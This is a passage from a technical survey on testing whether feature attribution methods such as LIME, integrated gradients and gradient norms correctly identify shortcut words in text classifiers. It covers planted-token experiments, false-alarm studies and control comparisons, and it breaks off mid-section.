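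These results are compatible because the overall ranking of words can stay similar while the top word in a single document changes. Most words in such data are only weakly correlated, and many differ so much in importance that retraining rarely reverses their order. But the top word in one document is often one of a few with high scores, and a small change in those scores can put another word first. For weakly correlated words, then, the theorem's coin toss does not realistically describe a global list, and a word's approximate place on that list is more dependable than its place at the top of one document.

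The least stable pair was "eternal" and "hell", with a flip rate of 18.6%. Both are religious words, but their correlation was only 0.371, so two words from the same topic can swap ranks without being near duplicates. The test did not include neural classifiers, which can represent a topic through combinations of words that a TF-IDF table lists separately.

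## Experiments that plant a shortcut word in the training data

A word list can stay the same when the classifier is retrained and still be wrong about which words the classifier relies on. To count the words an attribution method misses, researchers need a classifier that they already know relies on certain words. They can make one by inserting tokens that determine the label into the training data, training the classifier, and checking that it has learned the rule. They then test whether each attribution method gives those tokens the highest scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this design important because, unlike human highlights, it provides a controlled answer about what the model relies on.

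### Checking that the model uses the planted word

A classifier may ignore a planted word that predicts the label perfectly if something else in the text predicts it just as well. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) identifies this problem in a test with images of dogs and birds. The background of each image matched the animal, and the test's designers assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background. But a classifier trained on these images could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so a highlight on the animal might have been correct.

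To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues make the original labels less useful by keeping each one with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. They then plant a feature that matches the new label. A classifier that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r=0.5$, this is no better than guessing, so a classifier that gets 97% of 1,000 test texts right must be using the planted feature.

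Filippova and Ebert, working with Jasmijn Bastings and two other colleagues at Google, built a similar safeguard into the most detailed planted-word study of text classifiers described here. They took random texts from a dataset, inserted special tokens that occur nowhere else in the data, and set each label by a rule, whatever the text said. They added these texts to the original training data, which made it 20% larger. They used three rules:

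- Single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the same two tokens set the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: if both tokens are present, the one that comes first sets the label.

Filippova and Ebert illustrate the last rule with the invented words "zeroa" and "onea". The sentence "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0, although it is favorable. If only "zeroa" is inserted, the sentence keeps its positive label. For both two-token rules, they also put single tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, to teach the classifier that one token alone does not determine the label.

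They applied each rule to three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. For each of the nine combinations they trained a BERT classifier and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word after another. They then made two checks on test texts that all contained the shortcut:

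1. Classifiers trained with the shortcut should be almost perfect. Their accuracy was never below 99.7%.
2. Classifiers trained only on the original data should do no better than chance. Their accuracy was 50%.

The second result shows that the other words in these texts do not predict the label, so the first result must come from the planted tokens. Average accuracy on the original test data fell by at most 0.6 points, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the shortcut.

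These checks are less conclusive for the token-in-context rule. Every synthetic test text contains the third token, so a classifier that ignored it would still label them all correctly. Training on ordinary texts with a single token favors learning the full rule, but the accuracy figures do not prove that the classifier learned it.

### Precision at k for BERT and LSTMs

Filippova and Ebert measured success mainly by precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens that decide the label, either one or two. It is the share of a method's $k$ highest-scored tokens that are planted ones, averaged over a set of texts $D$:

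$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

If a method ranks "zeroa" first and "charming" second in the example above, it scores 0.5 for that text. Because $k$ equals the number of planted tokens, a precision of 0.8 also means the method missed 20% of them.

The table gives the range of results over the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 copies of each text, with some words replaced by the unknown-word token. The filler baseline for integrated gradients (IG) consists of mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM.

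| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, two-token rules | LSTM, single token | LSTM, two-token rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |
| IG, filler baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |

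For BERT, the gradient norm was clearly the best method. It reached at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings, and its lowest result was 0.87, for the token-in-context rule in long film reviews. This was surprising, since some researchers had considered the gradient norm unsuitable because it is never negative and so cannot show which label a word supports. LIME found single tokens almost every time but missed 12% to 41% of the tokens in two-token rules.

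IG with a zero baseline missed at least 41% of the planted tokens in every BERT setting. Its scores matched those of gradient times input. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 did not help, but replacing the zero baseline with mask tokens raised precision for a single token in long reviews from 0.59 to 0.99.

For the LSTM, the ranking was largely reversed. Gradient times input found every planted token, while the gradient norm had a precision of only about 0.5 on two-token rules. Filippova and Ebert suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, but they did not test this explanation. The reversal means that a method's success on one type of network is weak evidence that it will work on another. They also used only one training run per setting, so their results do not show how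 much precision would vary with retraining.

A second measure, the mean rank, shows how far down a method's ranking a user must go to find all the planted tokens. For the token-in-context rule in long reviews, LIME had a precision of 0.77 on BERT but a mean rank of 97. With that precision, LIME must have put both tokens at the top, for a rank of 2, in at least 54% of reviews. The average rank in the rest must then have been over 200. Since the reviews were roughly that long, LIME probably often gave one planted token a negative score, as if it counted against the label. A user would then have seen one token highlighted strongly and the other in the opposite color.

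LIME's settings also affected the results. LIME found the single token in 67% of the Wikipedia comments when it used 100 thinned copies, and in all of them when it used 3,000. For the token-in-context rule in short reviews, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced missing words with the unknown-word token, 0.62 when it used the mask token and 0.63 when it deleted the words. Filippova and Ebert think the unknown-word token did better because the classifiers had seen it, but not the mask token, during training on the task. This explanation fits Hase and colleagues' objection to altered texts unlike any that the model saw in training.

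### Why an earlier test found so few planted words

A year earlier, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) reported much worse results for BERT in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They altered 30% of the training sentences in a film-review dataset, adding "dragon" if the review was positive and "lizard" if it was negative. The plain gradient ranked the planted word first in only 12.1% of these sentences, and IG did so in 13.5%.

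Filippova and Ebert attribute this to how the software turned each word's gradient, which is a list of numbers, into one score. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took the average, in which positive and negative numbers cancel out. For example, the list (3, −3) has an average of 0 but a norm of about 4.2. When Filippova and Ebert averaged the gradients of their own BERT classifiers, precision on single tokens was between 0.39 and 0.44, compared with 0.99 for the norm.

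This is good evidence that averaging does serious harm, but averaging doesn't explain the whole difference, since 0.39 is still about three times the figure Pezeshkpour and colleagues found. The way they planted the words may also have contributed. "Dragon" appeared only in reviews that were already positive, so the classifier could get the label from the rest of the sentence and may have relied only partly on the planted word. If so, some of the attributions counted as misses were correct.

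Pezeshkpour and colleagues did much better with methods that also search the training data. These methods retrieve the training texts that most influenced a prediction, or that most resemble the text being classified in the model's internal representation, and then look for the words that distinguish those texts from others. The best version found the planted word 99% of the time. It used a bag-of-words model to distinguish the most similar training texts from the least similar. Like a linear student, this model can give weight to words that the classifier ignores.

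Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested a shortcut that occurs naturally in the data. Some film reviews include a rating such as "8/10", and classifiers learn to use it. When they replaced the rating with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones, 38% of predictions changed. Removing the rating changed only 9%, presumably because most reviews contained other evidence. The gradient placed a number from 1 to 10 among the five highest-scored tokens in 64% of reviews, and IG did so in 78%. The best methods that searched the training data found one in 98% or 99%.

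### A shortcut made of common words

Planted words can be common. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned labels to 12,000 beer reviews. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and were the only evidence of the label.

They tested attention, a part of some neural networks that weights each word when combining the words into a representation of the whole text. Developers sometimes read these weights as explanations. An LSTM with attention learned the rule with over 97% accuracy, but in the first run the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their share of the words. Their average share of the attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%, whereas a faithful measure of importance would have given them close to 100%.

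In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, while those in the first half were random. The informative articles received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the uninformative ones about 13%. The results also varied widely between training runs, although every run produced an accurate classifier. Attention weights therefore did not distinguish the articles that the classifier needed for accurate predictions from the random ones.

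Rationale models, which first select some of the words and then classify the text using only those, did better. When all the articles were informative, nearly all of these models selected them almost perfectly. When only half were informative, a version trained by reinforcement learning missed some of the informative articles and selected many uninformative ones. Every selected word was an input to the classifier, but a reader could not tell which of them affected the prediction.

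Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP only on images. They planted features such as watermarks and brightness changes, and trained classifiers that could succeed only by using those features. SHAP did best, but on average it placed just 69% of its attribution inside the altered regions, which covered 40% of the image.

### Documents spliced from different topics

An older design leaves the training data unchanged and builds unusual test texts. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, trained classifiers to recognize which of 20 online discussion groups a post came from. They then shuffled the sentences of the test posts and joined them into ten-sentence documents. If a classifier assigns such a document to the electronics group, for example, an attribution method scores a hit when its highest-scored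 word comes from an electronics post.

Here topic is the task and not a confound, but the experiment shows how well the methods find topic words that occur naturally. The table gives the share of hits for five types of network, with the LSTM also listed separately:

| Method | Range over five networks | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.83–0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleting seven neighboring words at a time | 0.77–0.84 | 0.77 |
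| Integrated gradients | 0.60–0.89 | 0.60 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.54–0.82 | 0.54 |
| Gradient norm | 0.25–0.79 | 0.25 |
| Random word | 0.19–0.22 | 0.22 |

LIMSSE is Poerner and colleagues' variant of LIME. It runs the classifier on passages of one to six consecutive words, rather than on texts with scattered words deleted, and fits a linear model to the results. Each passage leaves out nearly all of the other topic words, so a word no longer looks unimportant merely because others could replace it.

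Leave-one-out did worst on the LSTM, where deleting seven neighboring words at a time raised the share of hits from 0.54 to 0.77. Poerner and colleagues cite earlier findings that perturbation methods can overlook relevant words when there are more of them than the method removes at once. The calculations for interchangeable topic words predict this effect. The difference was much smaller for the other networks, and only 0.02 for one of them, a convolutional network.

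The gradient norm barely beat a random choice on the LSTM, and it was also weak on LSTMs in Filippova and Ebert's two-token tests. Poerner and colleagues suspect that it fails because it does not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. That cannot fully explain the failure, since the same method later worked so well on BERT.

A hit is a generous standard because a method needs to place only one word in the right part of the document and may miss every other topic word. The standard can also be wrong, because a sentence from another group's post may contain a word the classifier treats as a sign of electronics. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the absolute figures.

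They also give the example of the surname "Kolstad", which no reader would connect with electronics. It occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in posts to the electronics group. One attribution method marked the name as evidence for electronics, but a person who marked the relevant words in the same post did not. Poerner and colleagues think the classifier probably did use the name, which would make the highlight faithful but implausible.

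### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, made the planted words more realistic. They built a dataset, ActorCorr, from film reviews cut to two sentences each, and replaced an actor's name in the reviews with another of the same gender. In the training data, one arbitrarily chosen name, such as Morgan Freeman, appeared only in positive reviews, and another, such as Adam Sandler, appeared only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label the reviews.

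The shortcuts appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, about 72 of them, but had a large effect on the test reviews:

| Name in the test review | Accuracy, positive reviews (%) | Accuracy, negative reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original actor | 84.1 | 69.9 |
| Actor planted in positive reviews | 96.8 | 33.4 |
| Actor planted in negative reviews | 54.3 | 87.4 |

When the name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by 29.8 points for positive reviews and 36.5 for negative ones. When 1% of the training reviews contained shortcuts, the classifier got nearly all reviews with a contradictory name wrong.

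At lower frequencies, the classifier did not always learn the shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the experiment with four pairs of actors. At a frequency of 0.1%, putting the positive actor's name into negative reviews lowered accuracy by about 15 points for two of the pairs and by less than one point for the other two. An attribution method that assigned no importance to the name would have been wrong about the first two classifiers and nearly right about the others.

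Imperfect shortcuts also hurt the classifier. At the same frequency of 0.1%, names that matched the label in only 80% of their training reviews still lowered its score by 4 points when they pointed to the wrong label.

Eshuijs and colleagues then replaced the network's internal signals for a planted name with those for an ordinary name and recorded which replacements changed the prediction. The effect depended mainly on a few attention heads in the last layers. These components copy information from earlier words to a later position, here the one where the model predicts the label. The heads pushed the prediction toward one label as soon as they detected the name, before the model had processed the whole review. Switching them off reduced the average loss from 30 points to 6 and hardly changed accuracy on reviews with the original names.

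This led them to a new attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the set $H$ of heads whose output clearly favors one label. The score of token $i$ is then

$$\text{HTA}_i=\sum_{h\in H} A_{h,i}\cdot \text{LD}_{h,i}$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the token, and $\text{LD}_{h,i}$ measures how strongly the information that the head would copy from the token favors one label over the other. HTA needs a single run of the model, while LIME needed at least 1,000 in this experiment.

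To compare HTA with LIME and IG, they inserted either the name planted in negative reviews or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews. They then measured how well the size of each method's score for the name separated the two cases. HTA and LIME were about equally good at scoring planted names higher than random ones, and both were better than IG. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, which makes it easier to choose a threshold when it isn't known which names were planted.

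The comparison probably favors HTA, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed HTA after studying how the same kind of model processed the same kind of shortcut. The comparison also gave every method the position of the name. A method did well if the planted name scored higher than a random name in the same position, even if ten other words in the review scored higher than the planted name. The results are therefore not comparable with precision at $k$, and they do not show whether an auditor who had never suspected actors would have noticed the name.

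The methods also disagreed about reviews without planted names. In a review that ended with "Rating: 4/10", the highest score went to "10" under HTA, "vampire" under LIME and "annoy" under IG. In another review, HTA scored part of the name "Tarantino" highest. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that the name could be a natural shortcut, but the highlight alone is not enough to confirm this. They also warn that HTA may mislead when a model considers the whole sentence. The model may then store its conclusion at the final full stop, and HTA would highlight the full stop instead of the words that led to the conclusion.

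### Tests on newer language models

BERT and GPT-2 are small and old by current standards, and Filippova and Ebert warn that models of a different size or depth may give different results. *XAI-Units* (2025) comes closer to current practice because it includes a test of five attribution methods on TriggerLLM, a fine-tuned large language model. Methods that fit a linear model, as LIME does, had trouble with TriggerLLM's nonlinear behavior, though their scores were still reasonable. The paper also questions whether IG suits language models at all, because IG's path from the baseline passes through points that match no real text.

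*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six methods on two BERT-type classifiers, including ModernBERT, using artificial sequences of commas and periods. On the same classification task, the plain gradient and IG differed in which positions and which punctuation mark they tended to rank first. Filippova and Ebert placed tokens at random, which averages over such preferences. A method with a good average might therefore still do poorly when a topic word always appears in the same place, such as the opening of a review.

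Neither study repeats the two-token rules on a large current model, so the advantage of the gradient norm has been shown only for BERT. The design also requires training the model on altered data, so it can test methods for classifiers that a company fine-tunes itself, but not directly for a finished commercial model that classifies texts by following a prompt.

### How a planted word differs from a topic

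Filippova and Ebert's tokens occur nowhere else in the data and have no meaning apart from the rule. A word such as "flight" is common, appears under both labels, and has a meaning the model learned before training on the complaints. Actor names and articles are more natural than the tokens, but they have little to do with the rest of the review, whereas topic words are related to much of the text around them.

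A planted token also decides the label, whereas a topic usually makes one label only somewhat more likely. Researchers cannot easily make the planted token less decisive without losing the known answer. Zhou and colleagues worked out how much credit it should get if the original labels keep some of their value. Let $a(M)$ be a classifier's accuracy when it can use only the planted feature, $a(O)$ its accuracy with only the original text, $a(M,O)$ its accuracy with both, and $a(\varnothing)$ its accuracy with neither. The planted feature's share of the total Shapley value is

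$$\frac{[a(M)-a(\varnothing)]+[a(M,O)-a(O)]}{2\,[a(M,O)-a(\varnothing)]}$$

For a perfect classifier with two equally common labels, $a(M)$ and $a(M,O)$ are 1, $a(\varnothing)$ is 0.5, and $a(O)$ is at most $r$, the probability of keeping an original label. The planted feature's share of the credit is therefore at least $1.5-r$. With $r=0.5$, the share must be 100%. With $r=0.9$, it could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on how much the classifier has learned from the original text, so a method that gives the planted feature 65% might be right or might miss about a third of its influence.

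Topic words can substitute for one another, unlike the tokens in Filippova and Ebert's rules. In their two-token rules, each token matters by itself because removing either one cancels the rule. When any one of several topic words is enough, leave-one-out and a plain gradient give each word a score of zero, as calculated earlier. The gradient norm, the most accurate method for BERT in these experiments, may therefore be among the least reliable for a topic. The beer reviews come closest to testing this, because every article in a review repeats the same clue, but Zhou and colleagues used them only for attention and rationale models.

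## Highlights on words the model does not rely on

The planted-word experiments mainly measured misses. The most direct test for false alarms used images.

### A hospital tag that the model ignores

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To measure a model's reliance on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the class the signal had marked in training. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% moved and "normal" if fewer than 10% did, whichever signal they added.

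They then computed heat maps for images with the tag. The ideal map for a spurious model highlights only the tag, and a normal model's map should look nothing like it. The table gives the similarity of the actual maps to this ideal, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high:

| Method | Hand, uses tag | Hand, ignores tag | Knee, uses tag | Knee, ignores tag | Dogs, uses tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
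|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. All four methods highlighted the tag for models that did not rely on it. For dogs, the plain gradient's maps matched a highlight on the tag slightly better when the model did not rely on the tag than when it did. The methods also missed the blurred background in models that relied on it, with similarities of only 0.13 to 0.35.

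Adebayo and colleagues tested two other types of explanation. Concept activation measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with examples, such as images with hospital tags. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes and was less prone to false alarms, but the user has to think of the concept first. Training point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction, helped only if the user chose a test image that contained the signal.

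In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
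|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model. Heat maps helped somewhat, lowering its rating by a point compared with no explanation, but not enough to stop anyone from using it. The medians show no evidence that heat maps made people view the normal model less favorably, so the false alarms in the similarity scores may not have affected their judgment.

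An auditor can apply the same design to text by comparing a classifier that relies on a topic with one that does not, using texts that mention the topic. The figures do not transfer to text, because they compare patterns of pixels, and a sentence has no close equivalent of a tag with sharp edges.

### Whether the heat maps contain the information anyway

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They constructed ideal heat maps and maps of pure noise for a simple task with a stripe as the spurious signal. The ideal maps scored 1 for similarity to the correct highlight, but the noise still scored 0.965. However, Adebayo and colleagues had measured a similarity below 0.005 even between natural images, so the score must depend heavily on details such as how the maps are scaled. The objection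 may therefore apply less to the figures from Adebayo and colleagues.

Cardozo and colleagues propose instead measuring how accurately a second classifier can predict from an explanation whether the model it explains is spurious. An accuracy of 0.5 means the explanation contains no usable information. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on images of simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30.

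For integrated gradients, accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one dataset and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the other. On the second dataset, it was at least 0.98 even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to unrelated classes, although a person would see nothing suspicious in their attribution maps.

This is good evidence that the heat maps differ between the two kinds of model, but it does not rule out false alarms. A method could highlight the stripe for both kinds, slightly more strongly for one, and the second classifier could learn that difference. The second classifier also learned from 140 models whose status was known, while an auditor usually has one model and no such examples.

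### Text in which some words cannot affect the prediction

In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) counted false alarms in beer reviews. They used a rationale model, which selects some of the words and predicts a rating from those alone. Unselected words can still matter if they influence the selection. For example, a model might see "very good", select only "very" and return the top rating, so "good" affects the result without being selected.

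To exclude such cases, they gave the model only the words it had selected and kept the review only if the model selected all of them again. The example would fail this test, because "very" alone is no reason for a top rating. They also required at least one selected word whose removal substantially changed the prediction. An explanation should rank that word above every unselected one.

For the three aspects of beer that the model rated, LIME gave its highest score to a word that contributed nothing to the rating in 4.2%, 14.8% and 2.9% of reviews. It ranked at least one such word above a clearly relevant one in 24.4%, 32.1% and 13.9% of reviews. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that KernelSHAP ranked an average of one irrelevant word ahead of a relevant one for two aspects and as many as nine for the third. L2X, a method that learns to pick out informative words, gave its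 top scores in one review to words including "mouthfeel", "lacing" and "and", along with a comma.

Some of these errors may reflect a difference in definitions. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that returns 0.7 if a text contains "nice", and 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice". When both words are present, the output depends only on "nice", yet the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". "Good" gets credit because the model would use it if "nice" were absent, much as interchangeable topic words get credit for being able to replace one another.

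*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) controlled the data instead of the model. It used female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic novels. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The label is the gender, so words such as "heart" occur equally often under every label and cannot predict the label. The verb is a partial exception, because the non-binary version has "touch" instead of "touches".

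They measured the share of the total attribution that fell on the gendered words. When they changed all the gendered words, the share was often above 0.25. In a second dataset, they changed only the words for the grammatical subject, and the share was mostly below 0.25, although the fine-tuned BERT classifiers were at least 90% accurate. Integrated gradients, LIME and a SHAP variant did best, but none did as well as scoring each word by its covariance with the label, a method that doesn't use the model.

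A low share does not always mean a misleading highlight. If "she" gets 0.2 of the attribution in a 20-word sentence and the other 19 words divide the rest equally, each of them gets about 0.04, so "she" still stands out clearly.

Highlights on other words are not always errors either. Wilming and colleagues point out that BERT learned associations between gender and words such as "kitchen" during pretraining, and it may still use them. In one sentence, a method gave a high score to the name "Bella", which carried no information about the label but which BERT probably associates with women. The model could also use uninformative words as suppressors, since it needs other words to identify the subject when only the subject's gender determines the label.

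A small network trained from scratch on these sentences, and so without earlier associations, produced higher shares with almost every method. This suggests that some of BERT's misplaced attribution reflected a real bias. But the small network also had only one attention layer, which may have made it easier to explain.

### When the evidence is a missing word

A classifier may choose a label because a text lacks certain words. For example, it might label a message "not a complaint" because the message has no words about air travel, but highlighting software can only color words that are present.

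Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested this with ten-word sentences. In one dataset, every sentence in the first class contained the name "John" and every one in the second contained "James". In another, a random word replaced "James", so the label depended only on whether the sentence contained "John". They fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa with different random seeds and kept 100 that were equally accurate. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the words.

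With two names, nearly all the relevance fell on the name, and the explanations hardly varied between models. Without "James", the second class had no word to serve as evidence. Relevance for that class was spread more evenly, but on average it was highest at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

The pattern was also fairly consistent across models. Loncour and colleagues correlated each model's word scores with the average scores of the other models and found a correlation of about 0.7 for the class without a name, compared with near 0 for random scores. An auditor who retrained the classifier and saw the same words highlighted could wrongly conclude that the highlights were correct. Averaging over retrained models makes rankings more stable, but it would not remove an error that the models share.

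The highlight around the replaced word may be partly correct. A random word can make a sentence incoherent, as Loncour and colleagues note, and the classifier might have used that as a clue. No similar explanation justifies the highlights at the beginning and end.

They found that stability differed between classes in real text too, using French press articles labeled as information or opinion. An earlier study of press articles, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), found that a simple model based on textual features gave identical explanations every time but was slightly less accurate.

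### Preferences for certain positions and kinds of word

*Explanation Bias is a Product* used artificial texts that contained no evidence for either class. Each was a sequence of about 20 tokens with a random label. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and periods, another mixed periods and commas, and a third put a set of different punctuation marks in random order. The researchers trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on each dataset with ten random seeds and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first.

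An unbiased method would choose every position equally often. The distance from this even spread runs from 0 to 1. A method that chose the first of 20 positions three-quarters of the time, and the others equally often, would have a distance of about 0.65. The table gives the range for four of the methods over the six combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | Distance for position | Distance for kind of token |
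|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.05–0.66 | 0.01–0.56 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.10–0.26 | 0.02–0.22 |
| LIME | 0.03–0.24 | 0.03–0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04–0.23 | 0.02–0.18 |

The plain gradient had the largest position bias, and in ModernBERT it was strongly biased toward the beginning of the text. A model trained on random labels may still respond more to some positions than others, so part of the bias could come from the model. But the methods disagreed about the same models, so some of it must come from the methods. Two common faithfulness tests, which measure how the prediction changes when the top-ranked word or everything else is removed, gave values near zero for every method and did not detect the gradient's bias.

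The same study included real sentences about subjects such as climate policy and Russian politics, labeled by whether they described a cause and effect, and the classifiers had F1 scores above 0.98. For BERT, LIME mostly ranked causal verbs such as "increases" and "weaken" first. For ModernBERT, integrated gradients highlighted some causal verbs but also punctuation and topic words, including "climate", "regime" and "emissions". The topic words might lead an auditor to suspect topic confounding, but the experimenters did not test whether ModernBERT relied on them, so the highlights could be false alarms or evidence of a real shortcut. In sentences without a causal relation, the methods highlighted more function words and punctuation, much as they spread relevance over arbitrary words when "John" was missing.

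Image classifiers provide indirect evidence that highlights can depend more on the input than on what the model learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. A faint watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks trained under the first condition used the watermark. Their score for separating the classes (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

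Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance under all three conditions, even when the network had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or evenly distributed in training explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to what stands out in the image. When they reversed the color coding so that darker pixels had higher numbers, some methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it.

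The watermark had a small effect even on networks trained without watermarks. Their score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one, which hardly justifies doubling the watermark's importance. Still, the experiment used only one type of image network with default settings, and words have no brightness. Rare words or words at the edge of a sentence might stand out to a language model in a comparable way, but this experiment cannot establish that.

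### Comparison with a model that lacks the shortcut

Before treating a highlight on "flight" as evidence of a shortcut, an auditor can check for a false alarm by running the same method, with the same settings and texts, on a classifier known not to have the shortcut. If "flight" scores just as high in that classifier, the highlight is not evidence that the audited classifier relies on the word.

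One way to make such a classifier is to train it on data in which messages about flights are no more likely to be complaints than other messages. The auditor should then check that the topic doesn't affect its labels, for example by adding a neutral sentence about a flight to other messages and counting how many labels change. Because scores vary with retraining, several control classifiers are better than one. If "flight" scores 0.30 in the audited classifier, the difference is informative when the word scores between 0.02 and 0.06 in five controls, but not when it scores between 0.20 and 0.35 in them.

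Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran a cruder version of this comparison in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, using four datasets and four BERT-type models. Their control was a copy of the trained classifier with random weights in the layers that turn the text's representation into a label. They listed the highest-scoring quarter of the words for the trained classifier and for the control, then divided the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 14% on this measure.

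| Method | Overlap, two trained classifiers (%) | Overlap, trained and control (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

KernelSHAP clearly distinguished the trained classifier from the control, but the gradient norm did not, even though it was the most precise method for BERT in Filippova and Ebert's planted-word tests. A method can therefore be good at finding a decisive word and still highlight much the same words when the layers that choose the label are random. The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradients, because the control kept the rest of the network, which may still respond most strongly to the same words.

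Zafar and colleagues also deleted words in order of their scores until the prediction changed. Even for the control, a network with random final layers, this took fewer deletions than a random order. They count this result as a failure, but the control still computes its output from the words, and a faithful method should identify the ones that affect it. The result does show that passing a deletion test is no evidence that the highlighted words reflect anything the classifier learned from its labels.

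Randomizing the final layer is a weak control for topic because it removes everything the classifier learned about the labels, not just the shortcut. A control trained on balanced data isolates the topic better, but the auditor must have access to the training data and suspect a particular topic. If the auditor cannot retrain a commercial model, the only available control may be a different classifier, whose scores could differ for many reasons besides the shortcut.

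## Studies of real corpora in which topic predicts the label

In a real corpus, nobody knows in advance which words a classifier relies on, so a highlight on a topic word needs a separate check. Researchers have done this by masking the suspect words, testing classifiers on texts from new sources, and changing which topics go with which labels. Some confounds were much smaller than the highlights suggested, and others were barely visible in the highlights.

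### Place names in translated text

Translated text differs subtly from text originally written in the same language. For example, it may be simpler or carry over habits from the source language. In *Explaining Translationese*, Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell the two apart, using about 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half of them originals and half translations from Spanish.

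A fine-tuned BERT model was 92.2% accurate, compared with 73.2% for a linear classifier that used 108 hand-designed linguistic features. When the linear classifier used BERT's internal representation of the texts instead, its accuracy rose to 92.0%. BERT's advantage therefore came from its learned features, but it was unclear whether these included topic.

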